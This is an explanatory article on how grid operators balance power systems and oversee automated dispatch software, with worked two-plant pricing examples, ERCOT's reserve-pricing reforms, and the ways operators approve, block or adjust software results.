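# Human oversight of automated control and market-dispatch software in power grids

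## How a power grid is balanced and what software does the work

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines and substations that carries electricity to customers at the moment they use it. A grid operator, the organisation that runs a region's transmission network, directs the grid from a control room staffed around the clock. Software does most of the routine work. It collects measurements from the field, adjusts generators every few seconds and issues new production orders and prices about every five minutes. Human oversight means anything people do to keep this software in check, from approving a single action to setting limits months ahead and studying the results later. How much people can do depends heavily on how fast the software runs. Some systems finish their work before anyone could read a screen, while others leave people most of a day to act.

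### Balance, frequency and voltage

Power grids store very little electricity. Storage made up less than 2 percent of US generating capacity in 2021, according to the *2024 Energy Primer* (2024), a handbook from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale electricity. Batteries have spread since then, but plants still have to produce most electricity as customers use it. Customers do little to adjust their demand to the supply. Most households pay a preset rate and never see the hourly price, so they use electricity whether or not the grid is short. The operator therefore has to adjust supply continuously to match demand across the grid.

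A grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand are in balance. Alternating current nominally completes 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe and Australia, and the generators in conventional power stations turn in step with it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, treats each interconnected grid as one large machine in which all the generators work together. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

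In steady conditions, frequency is the same across the whole grid. It shows whether supply is above or below demand and roughly by how much, but not which plant or region caused the imbalance.

Grid frequency always varies slightly, and the tolerances are narrow. An average of 60.002 Hz instead of 60 makes a clock that counts the cycles gain 1.2 seconds in ten hours. *System frequency*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the limits for continental Europe. A deviation of 0.02 Hz from the nominal 50 Hz activates the first reserves, one above 0.2 Hz triggers protection that disconnects networks and plants, and below 47.5 Hz there is an outage. The frequency normally stays well above that level. Continental Europe met its frequency quality target in 2024 and 2025, according to the *ALFC report 2025* by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

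To keep the grid balanced, the operator holds reserve, which is generating or demand-reducing capacity kept available for sudden losses and forecast errors. Early utilities learned to hold reserve because their generators had grown so large that nothing else could replace one that stopped. An isolated utility needs enough spare capacity to match its largest running unit. Utilities soon found it cheaper to build lines to their neighbours and share spare capacity, and FERC traces today's interconnected grid to that saving.

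If reserve runs out or cannot act fast enough, the remaining option is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid in balance. Operators can order it, and automatic devices can do it without an operator's command.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, needs separate attention because it varies from place to place. A town at the end of a long, heavily loaded line can have low voltage even when the frequency is exactly right, so each part of the network has its own voltage limits. Voltage that is too high damages insulation, while voltage that is too low can stall motors and, in a bad case, the drop can spread until voltage collapses across a region. Operators correct the voltage by switching equipment at substations and changing generator settings. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs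 the power system in eastern and southern Australia, coordinates voltages across its main transmission grid, as AEMO's *Visibility of the Power System* explains.

### Operators, monitors and regulators

North American rules split the operator's job between a balancing authority, which matches supply and demand within its area, and a reliability coordinator, which oversees reliability across a wider region. In much of the US, non-profit organisations known as regional transmission organisations or independent system operators run both the transmission system and the wholesale market. They serve two-thirds of US electricity demand.

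Their forerunners were power pools, the first of which, PJM, dates from 1927. Members handed control of their plants to a common operator and told it what each plant cost to run. The operator then used an energy management system to work out the cheapest way to meet demand. Today's dispatch software descends from this arrangement but uses sellers' offers instead of reported costs.

An operator that runs both the grid and the market is poorly placed to judge its own prices. This is one reason for having a market monitor, an independent unit or outside firm that checks offers and prices for signs that a seller has abused its position or that a rule works badly. The monitor does not control the grid. The regulator is above the monitor and decides on the market's rules. In most US markets the regulator is FERC, which considers proposed rule changes and complaints about unreasonable rates. FERC's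 *RTO in America* notes that Texas is an exception, because its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, answers to the state's utility commission and legislature. In 2006 FERC certified NERC as the organisation responsible for a separate set of rules on reliability, and NERC's standards have since become mandatory in the US. Monitors and regulators work over weeks and years, so the control room and its software handle whatever has to happen within the hour.

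### What the software measures

The control room depends on telemetry, the measurements that plants and substations send automatically. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems gather these measurements and carry operators' commands back to the equipment. Most SCADA systems poll their measuring points one after another, every two to six seconds, so the readings on the screen come from slightly different moments, which NERC considers good enough for balancing.

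Meter readings also conflict. A program called the state estimator combines the imperfect readings into one consistent picture of voltages and flows. For example, the meters at a substation might read 200 MW coming in on one line and 120 MW and 95 MW going out on two others. A substation stores no energy, so it can't send out 215 MW while receiving 200 MW. If the three meters deserve equal trust, the estimator changes each reading by 5 MW, to 205 MW in and 115 MW and 90 MW out, because this balances the flows with the smallest sum of squared changes.

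A real estimator does this for the whole network at once and gives more weight to the better meters. Spare meters help identify faulty ones. With only three readings, the program can detect an error but not which meter caused it, whereas a fourth meter at the far end of one of the lines may make that clear. The resulting estimate is used by programs that test whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or a plant and, in many markets, by the software that sends out production orders.

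### The layers of control, from milliseconds to a day

Arranged by speed, the systems that act on the grid look like this:

| System | Speed | What acts | Can a person intervene in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds to seconds | A device at a line, plant or substation | No |
| Governors | Milliseconds to seconds | A controller on each generator | No |
| Automatic generation control | A new calculation every few seconds | A central program | In the process, though not in each signal |
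| Dispatch engine | About every five minutes | A central program | Yes, but with minutes at most |
| Plant commitment and day-ahead market | Hours to a day | A central program, plant owners and operators | Yes |

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one spot and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a preset limit. In a short circuit on a transmission line, it has roughly a tenth of a second to act before the current starts to do serious damage, and control room operators learn of it from an alarm. Under-frequency relays protect the grid as a whole by cutting off preselected blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second when frequency drops to a set value. NERC regards this as a safety net for severe disturbances.

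Governors correct ordinary imbalances between supply and demand. A governor works like cruise control in a car. It measures the local frequency and feeds the generator more energy when the frequency drops. Somewhere on a large interconnected grid, a large generator is lost every day. According to NERC, the spinning mass of the remaining machines first gives up energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Motors on customers' premises then turn more slowly and draw less power. Governors then raise output until the frequency stops falling.

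In one such event in western North America, the frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. SCADA polls are two to six seconds apart, so the control room would have received between one and five new readings by then, hardly enough to work out what had happened, let alone respond. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through power electronics and have no spinning mass of this kind. They can imitate the response through sensing and control, though NERC says they do so "to varying degrees of success".

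Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency below its nominal value. Automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the control room, brings it back. It uses the frequency and the power flows to neighbouring areas to calculate how far its own area is out of balance, then signals selected generators to raise or lower their output. NERC expects this calculation at least every six seconds, which makes fifty or more in five minutes. Nobody checks each calculation, but operators watch the imbalance figure, and if it drifts they adjust plants by hand or arrange purchases from neighbours.

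In Australia, AGC corrects frequency and also turns each five-minute production order into a gradual ramp, so that plants don't jump from one level to the next. AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024) allows AGC to control a plant only if the plant signals through SCADA that it is available for remote control and AEMO selects the plant.

In continental Europe, the names of the reserves show where people become involved in balancing the grid. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a first reserve that acts within 30 seconds, an "automatic" reserve that takes over within five minutes and a "manual" reserve that follows after 15 minutes.

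Production orders come from the dispatch engine, an optimisation program that calculates, usually every five minutes, how much each plant should produce. Each run covers one dispatch interval. The University of Queensland's *What is the National Electricity Market?* explains that Australia's engine takes the sellers' offers, a demand forecast and the capacity of the lines between the market's five regions, then meets demand from the lowest-priced offers upward. The engine cannot always use the cheapest plant because it has to respect constraints, which are limits such as the capacity of a line or a reserve requirement. Within those constraints, it "maximises value of trade", according to AEMO's *Dispatch information*, and the same calculation produces the price.

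The five minutes between runs leave less than five minutes for review, because the data also have to arrive, the program has to solve the problem, and the results have to reach the plants. *The Dispatch Interval in the Real World*, from the Australian market-analysis site WattClarity, lists checks for situations that may call for a second run, such as obviously incorrect inputs. A person in the control room can notice that a whole solution looks odd, but checking every plant's target before it takes effect is much harder. AEMO can issue orders by other means if it judges that the normal channels are unavailable.

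Some decisions have to be made before the five-minute run. A large steam plant needs hours to start, so someone has to commit it (decide to have it running) well before anyone knows exactly how much power customers will want. Most US operators do much of this through a day-ahead market. According to FERC, the operator forecasts the next day's demand, plant owners offer to produce in each hour, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets the forecast. The result binds the sellers financially, and the real-time market then settles only the differences. In New England, the real-time market handles a much smaller volume than the day-ahead market (Ferris, 2026, *Markets and Pricing*). That volume can still matter a great deal to the person on shift because it includes the unexpected changes. At the day-ahead stage, staff have time to question a forecast, call a plant or start an extra one.

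### Three forms of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, classify the ways people can supervise AI in critical infrastructure. Most grid software is not AI in their sense, but their categories depend on when a person enters the decision, so they apply to any automatic system. "Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" fit grids without changes. Sharma and Pursiainen also distinguish fully automated operation within preset safety limits from "human in command", where people set goals and limits at a strategic level, chiefly for crises. For grids, it makes more sense to treat these last two as one category, because people chose the settings of even the fastest relay and can review its actions afterwards.

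**Approval** means that a person has to agree before each action happens. For example, someone has to decide before AEMO issues a direction, which is an order that intervenes in the market to keep the power system secure. AEMO issued one to participants in South Australia on 6 October 2025. It must then report publicly on each direction, under rules cited in its *Directions to SA Generators*.

**Supervision** means that the software acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can interrupt. Plants under Australian AGC get their orders this way. AEMO's staff don't approve each order, but they select which plants take remote orders, so they can also take a plant off remote control. This protects the grid only if somebody notices the trouble, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a steady stream of alerts can overwhelm operators. The power to interrupt also offers less protection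 when the software makes fifty calculations in five minutes and nearly all of them are fine, because a bad one is easy to miss.

**Limits and review** means that people decide beforehand what the software may do and examine afterwards what it did. Under-frequency relays are the clearest case. Engineers choose the frequency at which each relay acts and the customers it disconnects, and after an event they compare the recordings with the plan. Nobody can correct a wrong setting while the frequency is falling, so engineers have to check it before the relay goes into service or after it has acted. A grid uses all of these forms of oversight at once, sometimes on the same program. For example, operators watch the dispatch engine as it runs, but engineers wrote many of its constraints long before the shift began.

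## How dispatch software calculates orders and prices

The dispatch engine calculates both orders and prices by solving a single cost-minimisation problem. People choose many of the numbers in this problem, and their choices can move the price far more than the plants' fuel costs do.

### The cheapest way to meet demand

Two power stations are enough to show how the calculation works. Plant A offers up to 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. Plant B offers up to 400 MW at $50. The operator wants 100 MW of reserve, and capacity that a plant isn't using counts towards it. For each megawatt of missing reserve, the program adds a penalty of $1,000 an hour to the total cost. It therefore minimises this sum:

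20 × A's output + 50 × B's output + 1,000 × missing reserve

None of the quantities can be negative, and the solution has to satisfy these constraints:

- The outputs of A and B add up to demand.
- Each plant's output plus the reserve it holds stays within its capacity.
- The reserve on both plants plus the missing reserve comes to at least 100 MW.

With demand at 880 MW, A produces its full 600 MW because it is cheaper, and B produces the other 280 MW. B still has 120 MW unused, which more than covers the reserve requirement. The hourly cost is $26,000.

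The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) solves a much larger problem of the same kind. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) defines the total to minimise as the sum of generation costs, reserve costs, a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand, and a penalty for exceeding network limits.

### The price of one more megawatt

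The engine sets the price, known as the marginal price, at the cost of serving one more megawatt. At 881 MW of demand, A is already at full output, so B supplies the extra megawatt and the total cost rises by $50. Both plants receive $50 per MWh, even though A offered to produce for $20. If demand were 500 MW, A could supply the next megawatt and the price would be $20.

Every constraint has a shadow price, which is the change in total cost when its limit moves by one unit. The energy price is the shadow price of the requirement that supply equal demand. A constraint met with room to spare has a shadow price of zero. At 880 MW, the example grid has 20 MW more reserve than it needs, so requiring one more megawatt of reserve would add no cost.

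Network limits make the price differ from place to place. Suppose the line from plant A to the customers can carry only 590 MW. A then produces 590 MW and B produces 290 MW, which still leaves 110 MW of reserve on B. One more megawatt costs $50 at the customers' location but $20 next to plant A, because A can produce more cheap power but the line can't carry it to the customers. The $30 difference is the line's shadow price.

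In general, the engine calculates a local price by starting with the system-wide energy price and subtracting an amount for each congested line. That amount is the line's shadow price multiplied by the share of a megawatt produced at that location that would flow over the line. All of Plant A's output flows over its line, so its local price is $50 − $30 = $20. On a real network, power spreads over parallel paths, and the share can be as low as a few percent. The share is negative where extra production relieves the line, so the local price there rises.

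### Choosing energy and reserve together

In the example so far, reserve costs nothing because B has idle capacity. If there is no line limit but B responds too slowly for its spare capacity to count as reserve, A has to hold back 100 MW. A then produces 500 MW and B produces 380 MW, and the hourly cost rises to $29,000.

Reserve now has a price as well. To hold one more megawatt of it, A would produce one megawatt less, which saves $20, and B would produce one more, which costs $50, so the reserve price is $30. Plant A earns a margin of $30 on each megawatt it sells as energy ($50 less its offer of $20) and also $30 on each megawatt it holds in reserve. Following its orders therefore costs it nothing, but this only works if one calculation sets both prices.

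Texas did not do this kind of calculation in real time until December 2025. Before then, the day-ahead market assigned reserve to market participants, and the five-minute engine worked around those assignments, as Drake, ERCOT's director of market design, explains in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (2026). This can waste money. Suppose the day-ahead market placed 100 MW of reserve on plant A, and the next day plant B had idle capacity that was fast enough to provide it. An engine that couldn't move the reserve would keep A at 500 MW and spend $29,000 an hour instead of $26,000.

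### Penalties for limits the engine cannot meet

If demand in the original two-plant example rises to 950 MW, demand and reserve together total 1,050 MW, but the plants can supply only 1,000 MW. If every constraint were absolute, the problem would have no solution, and the engine would return no orders when the operators most need them. The penalty avoids this by letting the engine break the reserve requirement at a stated cost.

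The engine therefore orders 600 MW from A and 350 MW from B, which leaves only 50 MW of reserve. One more megawatt of demand would cost $50 for B's energy and reduce the reserve by a megawatt, adding the $1,000 penalty, so the price is $1,050.

When demand passes 900 MW, spare capacity drops below 100 MW and the price jumps from $50 to $1,050, even though no plant has become more expensive to run. The higher price is called a scarcity price, and the size of the jump depends entirely on the penalty that people chose.

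Penalties also rank the limits by importance, because the engine breaks the limit with the lowest penalty first. In the Texas day-ahead market, the penalty for a mismatch between supply and demand is $5 million per MWh, while the penalties for network limits are between $300,000 and $1.05 million. These high penalties keep the engine from breaking a limit to avoid the cost of starting a plant. An authorised operator can change them with the agreement of the responsible ERCOT director.

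Real-time penalties have to be much lower because they directly affect prices. For network limits, ERCOT uses penalties of $2,800 to $5,251 per megawatt, which determine how much the engine will spend to protect a line. Suppose moving one megawatt of production from one plant to another takes just 0.02 MW off an overloaded line. With a penalty of $4,500, the move is worth at most $90, so the engine won't make it if the second plant costs $100 more than the first.

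ERCOT could raise the penalty, but that would also affect prices elsewhere. The penalty would have to be $100,000 for the engine to replace free energy with a $2,000 offer in this case. If the line stayed overloaded, the price would then rise by $50,000 per MWh at a location where each extra megawatt of production took half a megawatt off the line. Because ERCOT's penalties are lower, the engine sometimes leaves a line overloaded, and operators have to find another remedy, such as switching lines or starting more plants.

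### Reserve demand curves

A reserve demand curve replaces a single penalty, such as $1,000 for every missing megawatt of reserve, with a series of values that rise as reserve runs down. The values rise because losing the first of 100 MW hardly matters, but losing the last could leave customers without power.

The usual theory comes from the Harvard economist William Hogan, whose proposal ERCOT (2024) quotes in a report on the Texas curve. Under this theory, another megawatt of reserve is worth the probability that the operator will have to disconnect customers, multiplied by the value of lost load, the amount assigned to each MWh that customers want but don't get. If that amount is $5,000, the $1,000 penalty in the example corresponds to a 20 percent chance of disconnecting customers.

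The probability can come from data, but the value of lost load requires a judgement about how much harm an outage does. MISO, which operates the central US grid, decided that its figure of $3,500 was too low and won FERC's approval to raise it to $10,000, according to RTO Insider's *Operating Reserve Demand Curve (ORDC)*. In a shortage, that change alone can nearly triple the value of reserve.

### The older Texas price adder

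Hogan originally proposed that Texas optimise energy and reserve together in real time. ERCOT's staff then worked with him on a substitute that it could introduce quickly and "at a fraction of the cost", as ERCOT's *Scarcity Pricing Using ORDC for Reserves* (2018) puts it. From 2014 on, the engine first calculated the orders and the energy price, and a separate formula then added a payment for scarcity:

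adder = probability of falling below minimum reserve × (value of lost load − energy price)

ERCOT compared past hour-ahead forecasts of reserve with the actual reserve and fitted a normal distribution to the errors. It used this distribution to estimate the probability that the current reserve would fall below a minimum, which was 2,000 MW at first and 3,000 MW from January 2022. When reserve was already at the minimum, the formula used a probability of 100 percent. Reserve available within 30 minutes earned more than slower reserve because only the faster reserve could help in the first half of the coming hour.

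For example, if the energy price is $50, the value of lost load is $5,000 and the probability is 10 percent, the adder is 0.10 × ($5,000 − $50) = $495 and the final price is $545. If the energy price is already $4,800, the same probability adds only $20. Subtracting the energy price keeps the final price from exceeding the value of lost load. It also means that the price of reserve can fall almost to zero in a severe shortage, because the energy price is already near the cap. ERCOT (2014) acknowledged this strange side effect when it set out the method.

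The adder depended at least as much on its settings as on the state of the grid. The value of lost load was originally $9,000, fell to $2,000 after the winter storm of February 2021 and rose to $5,000 in January 2022. With energy at $50 and a probability of 10 percent, those values would have given adders of $895, $195 and $495. ERCOT also shifted the probability curve in 2019 and 2020, which raised the adder at a given level of reserve. In November 2023 it introduced minimum adders of $10 and $20 that applied when fast reserve fell below set levels.

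The adder was small on most days, and its average fell from $5.18 per MWh in 2022 to $0.23 in the first nine months of 2024, which ERCOT attributes partly to higher reserves. A more basic weakness was that the formula ran after the engine had issued its orders, so it could not move reserve from one plant to another. It could still raise the price in a shortage, which encouraged plants to be available.

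### What Texas changed on 5 December 2025

On 5 December 2025, ERCOT began including the value of reserve in its dispatch engine's calculations. It was the last US grid operator to do so, according to RTO Insider's *RTC Deployed, ERCOT Takes on New Challenges in 2026* (2026). Every five minutes, the engine now calculates whether each available megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve. If it uses reserve capacity for energy, it reassigns the reserve to other generators, batteries or customers that can reduce their demand (ERCOT, 2025). ERCOT also began to model each battery as one device, rather than as a generator and a separate customer, each with its own offers.

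Each type of reserve now has its own demand curve, from regulation, which AGC uses to correct small imbalances, to non-spinning reserve, which can come from plants that are not yet running. ERCOT's *RTC* (2025) describes how to build the curves. ERCOT takes reserve levels from June 2014 to August 2025, calculates what the shortage formula would have paid at each level and fits one combined curve to the results. It then divides that curve among the reserve types. The new prices therefore follow the old ones by design, especially when reserve is short.

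The original plan divided the curve by giving the most valuable type of reserve the top, the next type the following slice, and so on. Potomac Economics, which monitors the Texas market, objected that the engine would not be able to trade one type against another efficiently and that non-spinning reserve would be too cheap in a shortage. ERCOT adopted the firm's alternative, which lets the curves overlap. The highest price for non-spinning reserve equals the value of lost load, and the highest price for upward regulation is $4,052 above that.

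The penalty for leaving demand unmet also includes that $4,052. It is the sum of the value of lost load, the real-time offer cap and $4,052.01. The cap is $2,000, according to ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025), so with a value of lost load of $5,000 the penalty is $11,052.01. This is one cent more than it would cost to take the last megawatt of upward regulation from a plant that offers energy at the cap, so the engine uses up that reserve before it leaves any demand unmet. For surplus generation, the penalty price is −$250 per MWh, so the price can become sharply negative.

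The engine can now calculate prices above the value of lost load, so ERCOT lowers them afterwards. *Implementation Details of NPRR1290* (ERCOT, 2026) gives the formula, in force since 28 August 2026. If a local price is above the value of lost load, ERCOT reduces it by however much the system-wide energy price exceeds that value, but never to less than the value itself. For example, if the value of lost load is $5,000 and the energy price is $7,000, a local price of $7,600 becomes $5,600. The reduction removes the $2,000 excess in the energy price but keeps the $600 that comes from local congestion.

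Early results suggest that the engine is using the flexibility the new design allows. Drake reports that reserve often moves to different plants between the day-ahead and real-time markets, and that fewer network limits were binding than in November 2025. A comparison with a single month can't separate the effect of the new design from changes in weather and demand. ERCOT also had to correct some early problems by changing the solver model and tightening the solver's tolerance, so that it must come closer to the best possible solution before it stops.

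The change made it harder to review how much of the price comes from scarcity. Anyone could see that amount while the adder existed, but the energy price now includes it, and the software doesn't produce a separate figure. Potomac Economics' *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026) therefore no longer charts it.

### When the inputs are wrong

With real demand still at 880 MW, the example engine should set a price of $50. But if telemetry reports plant A's capacity as 500 MW instead of the actual 600 MW, the engine orders 500 MW from A and 380 MW from B. Only 20 MW then appears to be left for reserve, so the reserve seems to be 80 MW below the requirement and the engine sets the price at $1,050.

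The grid actually has all the reserve it needs, because A has another 100 MW available in addition to B's 20 MW. The error raises production costs by $3,000 an hour, since B now produces 100 MW that A could have produced for less. Buyers could lose much more. If they bought all their electricity at the real-time price, they would pay $924,000 an hour instead of $44,000.

FERC's rules don't distinguish an apparent shortage caused by a wrong capacity reading from a real one. *Settlement Intervals and Shortage*, a 2016 FERC rule, requires operators to use shortage pricing in every interval in which a shortage "is indicated" during the pricing calculation.

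The opposite error can hide a real emergency. Suppose true demand is 1,050 MW, more than both plants can produce, and the operators disconnect 200 MW of customers. The meters now show 850 MW of demand because disconnected customers use no electricity. The engine orders 600 MW from A and 250 MW from B, counts 150 MW of reserve and returns a price of $50, although the disconnected customers still have no power.

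| Case | Real demand | Real capacity | Demand in the program | Capacity in the program | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough reserve | 880 MW | 1,000 MW | 880 MW | 1,000 MW | $50 |
| Real reserve shortage | 950 MW | 1,000 MW | 950 MW | 1,000 MW | $1,050 |
| Wrong capacity reading | 880 MW | 1,000 MW | 880 MW | 900 MW | $1,050 |
| Customers disconnected | 1,050 MW | 1,000 MW | 850 MW | 1,000 MW | $50 |

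The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the price depends only on the figures in the program. If those figures are wrong, the price can be high without a shortage or low during one.

Something like the last case happened in Texas on 2 February 2011. King's *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve* shows that the energy price reached the cap in only some intervals, although some customers remained disconnected until after 13:00.

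To address this, ERCOT now runs the dispatch calculation twice. The dispatch run produces the orders. The pricing run repeats the calculation with inputs that account for the operators' emergency actions, and ERCOT adds the resulting price difference to the market price. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026) includes ordered load shedding among these actions. In the example, the pricing run would add the missing 200 MW back to demand. Demand would then exceed total capacity, so the run would return a scarcity price.

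Using two runs can also make orders and prices conflict. If the dispatch run sets plant B's output at 250 MW but the pricing run produces a scarcity price, B would earn far more by producing its full 400 MW. The grid would then have 150 MW too much. Another weakness is that Texas adds the same amount to prices everywhere, even if the operators acted on a local problem. ERCOT's *Reliability Deployment Price Adder Fix to Provide Locational Price Signals* (2026), which four companies put forward, describes a case in which congestion keeps power from West Texas out of East Texas. The adder could lead large customers in the west to cut their demand, which would leave even more wind and solar power there unused.

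Their proposal would use the local prices from the pricing run and pay plants enough that they gain nothing by ignoring their orders. An ERCOT committee recommended it unanimously on 26 August 2026. The software would take 12 to 18 months to build. The pricing run would still need the right figure for disconnected demand. If someone recorded 20 MW instead of 200 MW, the run would use a demand of 870 MW and the price would again be $50.

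## What operators can approve, change and override

Engineers choose penalties and reserve curves months ahead, but operators on shift can alter the dispatch engine's inputs, reject its results or order a plant directly within minutes. All US market operators allow such adjustments because their models are complex and never match the grid exactly, as the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) explains. The report comes from the Department of Market Monitoring at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid.

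| Intervention | What the operator sees | What the operator can do | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or blocking a solution | Proposed orders and prices | Accept a solution or stop it | Sends the orders or withholds them |
| Adjusting demand | A forecast that looks too low or too high | Add or subtract megawatts | Meets the adjusted demand and prices it |
| Hand-dressing | A reading that conflicts with those around it | Type in a plausible value | Estimates flows from the typed value |
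| Changing a constraint | A line close to its limit | Lower the limit or let the flow exceed it | Moves production or applies a penalty price |
| Ordering a plant outside the market | A need that the market result doesn't meet | Start a plant or change its output | Dispatches the other plants around it |
| Dispatching by hand | Late or missing results | Instruct plants directly | AGC keeps correcting small imbalances |

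### Approving and blocking dispatch solutions

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Its dispatchers must approve a solution from the dispatch software before it takes effect. PJM (2020) told its regulator that the software shows them how plants would perform under several scenarios. Each run produces three solutions, for low, medium and high demand, according to Monitoring Analytics (2021), the firm that monitors PJM's market. By approving one, a dispatcher also decides how much demand to prepare for.

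Dispatchers can also start a run by hand. PJM (2024) puts the average time from a state estimate to the approval of a solution at about five minutes, so the new orders are based on grid data that is already about five minutes old. Approval is the last check before AGC sends the orders to the plants, about ten seconds later.

This delay matters most when a large plant fails. On 6 July 2020, PJM called on its fast reserve, and the first solutions that accounted for the lost plant were ready two and a half to three minutes later. Until a dispatcher approves such a solution, plants still have electronic orders from before the failure. Monitoring Analytics found that these orders did not adequately reflect the operator's voice instructions. A plant could have an electronic order to stay at 300 MW while a dispatcher asks it for full output.

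Approval also affects prices, because a scarcity price can reach the market only if a dispatcher approves the solution that contains it. Monitoring Analytics (2019) counted 242,076 solved cases from January to May, of which 2,341 were short of reserve. Dispatchers approved 28 of these, or 1.2 percent, and PJM used 20 in calculating prices. In February and May, the engine produced 681 shortage cases, and dispatchers approved none.

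Most solutions go unused, with or without a shortage. The engine solved between five and six cases for every five-minute interval, so dispatchers who approved exactly one per interval would have approved about 18 percent. They approved cases with a shortage far less often than that. One possible reason is that the count includes all three demand scenarios. The high-demand scenario would run short most often, and dispatchers would be right to pass it over when they expected less demand. The count is also consistent with dispatchers avoiding solutions that had extreme prices.

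The criteria for approving solutions were also unclear at the time. In July 2018, PJM's supply fell too low, and the review that followed raised questions about who approved solutions and on what grounds. PJM's *Five minute dispatch and pricing* (2019) describes a "lack of transparency and consistency" in the process. FERC's rule on shortage pricing does not remove this discretion, because it covers shortages that appear in the pricing calculation and the dispatcher's choice comes before that calculation.

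PJM now lists each approved shortage case with its time and cause. It reported 34 cases for February 2026 (PJM, 2026), 19 for March, when the causes included a loss of generation (PJM, 2026), and 8 for June (PJM, 2026). In July, shortage prices applied in 41 five-minute intervals, about 0.5 percent of the month (PJM, 2026). Dispatchers therefore do approve shortages, but measuring how selective they were would also require the number of solutions showing a shortage that they did not approve.

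In California, operators review each five-minute result, and the orders and prices go out unless they block it. In the terms used earlier, they supervise, whereas PJM's dispatchers approve. CAISO introduced blocking in 2011, after staff and market participants worried that prices known to be wrong were still reaching the market. Operators typically block results because of incorrect telemetry, bad demand forecasts or wrong schedules for power from neighbouring areas. The software can also block a result automatically if it crosses a threshold, for example if demand appears to halve in one interval.

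The number of blocked intervals rose by about a third in 2025. Blocking often means CAISO doesn't have to correct a price later, so the rise could mean that the software produced more bad results or that operators caught more of them.

Operators can also block a single instruction to start or stop a plant. In 2025, about 63 percent of the instructions they blocked in CAISO's own area were orders to shut down. The monitor gives the example of pumped storage plants, which pump water uphill and later generate from it. CAISO's model doesn't include all their operating characteristics, so it can issue instructions that a plant cannot sensibly follow. An operator who knows the plant can recognise and block them.

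### Adjusting the demand forecast

An operator who expects more demand than the forecast shows can add megawatts to it, and the engine treats the adjusted figure as real demand. In the two-plant example, demand is 880 MW and the price is $50. If the operator adds 30 MW as a precaution, the engine orders 600 MW from plant A and 310 MW from plant B. That leaves 90 MW of reserve instead of the required 100 MW, so the price jumps to $1,050. If the extra demand never comes, AGC has to bring output back down by 30 MW, but buyers have already faced a scarcity price.

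California's operators make this adjustment on a large scale. In 2025, they added an average of about 1,400 MW to the 15-minute market's forecast between 6 and 7 p.m., when solar output falls and demand is high, but only about 430 MW to the five-minute market's forecast. The 15-minute market runs first and can bring extra plants online, and the smaller adjustment in the five-minute market leaves some of that capacity idle and ready to respond. The monitor confirms that operators use adjustments partly to create this spare capacity and partly to make up for errors in the model.

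The practice also raises prices in the 15-minute market above those in the five-minute market during these hours. In 2025, the average evening adjustment was about 400 MW lower than in 2023 and 2024, but the largest average morning adjustment rose to about 770 MW, from about 70 MW in 2024. CAISO shares its real-time market with many other grid operators in the western US, and the monitor calls CAISO's adjustments in the 15-minute market an outlier among them in size and frequency.

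Some of the largest adjustments were responses to unusual events, such as the low solar output on 14 and 15 March 2025, when operators added 2,500 MW or more in the middle of the day. Operators who can see clouds moving in have good reason to distrust a forecast. An adjustment they have made nearly every evening since 2017 is harder to justify that way. Because the evening need is so regular, engineers could write it into the model as an explicit reserve requirement with its own price.

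### Replacing a suspect measurement

Hand-dressing changes the data before they reach the dispatch engine. In the substation example, 200 MW came in and the outgoing meters read 120 MW and 95 MW. If a fourth meter shows 105 MW on the first outgoing line, the operator can replace the 120 MW reading with 105 MW so that the flows balance.

The typed value stays the same while the grid changes. An hour later, the real flows might be 240 MW in and 140 MW and 100 MW out. The program still has 105 MW for the first line, so 35 MW appears to be missing. If the estimator weights all three figures equally, it puts the flow on that line at about 117 MW, which is 23 MW too low, and a line close to its limit could appear to have spare capacity. Operators therefore have to keep a hand-dressed value up to date and remove it once the meter works again.

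Operators who don't catch a bad reading at this stage may still catch its effects. Incorrect telemetry can lead California's software to start or stop plants unnecessarily, and operators then block the instruction. Blocking it protects the plant, but the software still uses the bad reading in its next run.

### Tightening and relaxing network limits

Operators can also change how much power the engine may send over a line. If no available plant can relieve an overloaded line, PJM's operators may let the flow exceed the limit at the penalty price, which is $2,000 per MWh by default in real time.

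Lowering a limit is more controversial. PJM typically lowers it by five percent, so a line that can carry 1,000 MW would have a limit of 950 MW in the engine. If the flow is 970 MW and no plant can reduce it, the engine counts a 20 MW violation and applies the penalty, although the line can still carry another 30 MW. At a location where each extra megawatt of production would reduce the flow on the line by half a megawatt, the price rises by $1,000 per MWh.

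A margin allows for flows drifting in the five minutes between runs. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) claims that PJM lowers limits to trigger the penalty price, and that this is incorrect about 94 percent of the time. The firm wants PJM to support each reduction with analysis, including how much the line can carry in the current weather and how long it can exceed its normal limit. Its slides don't show how it calculated the 94 percent, so the figure is best read as one party's claim in a dispute.

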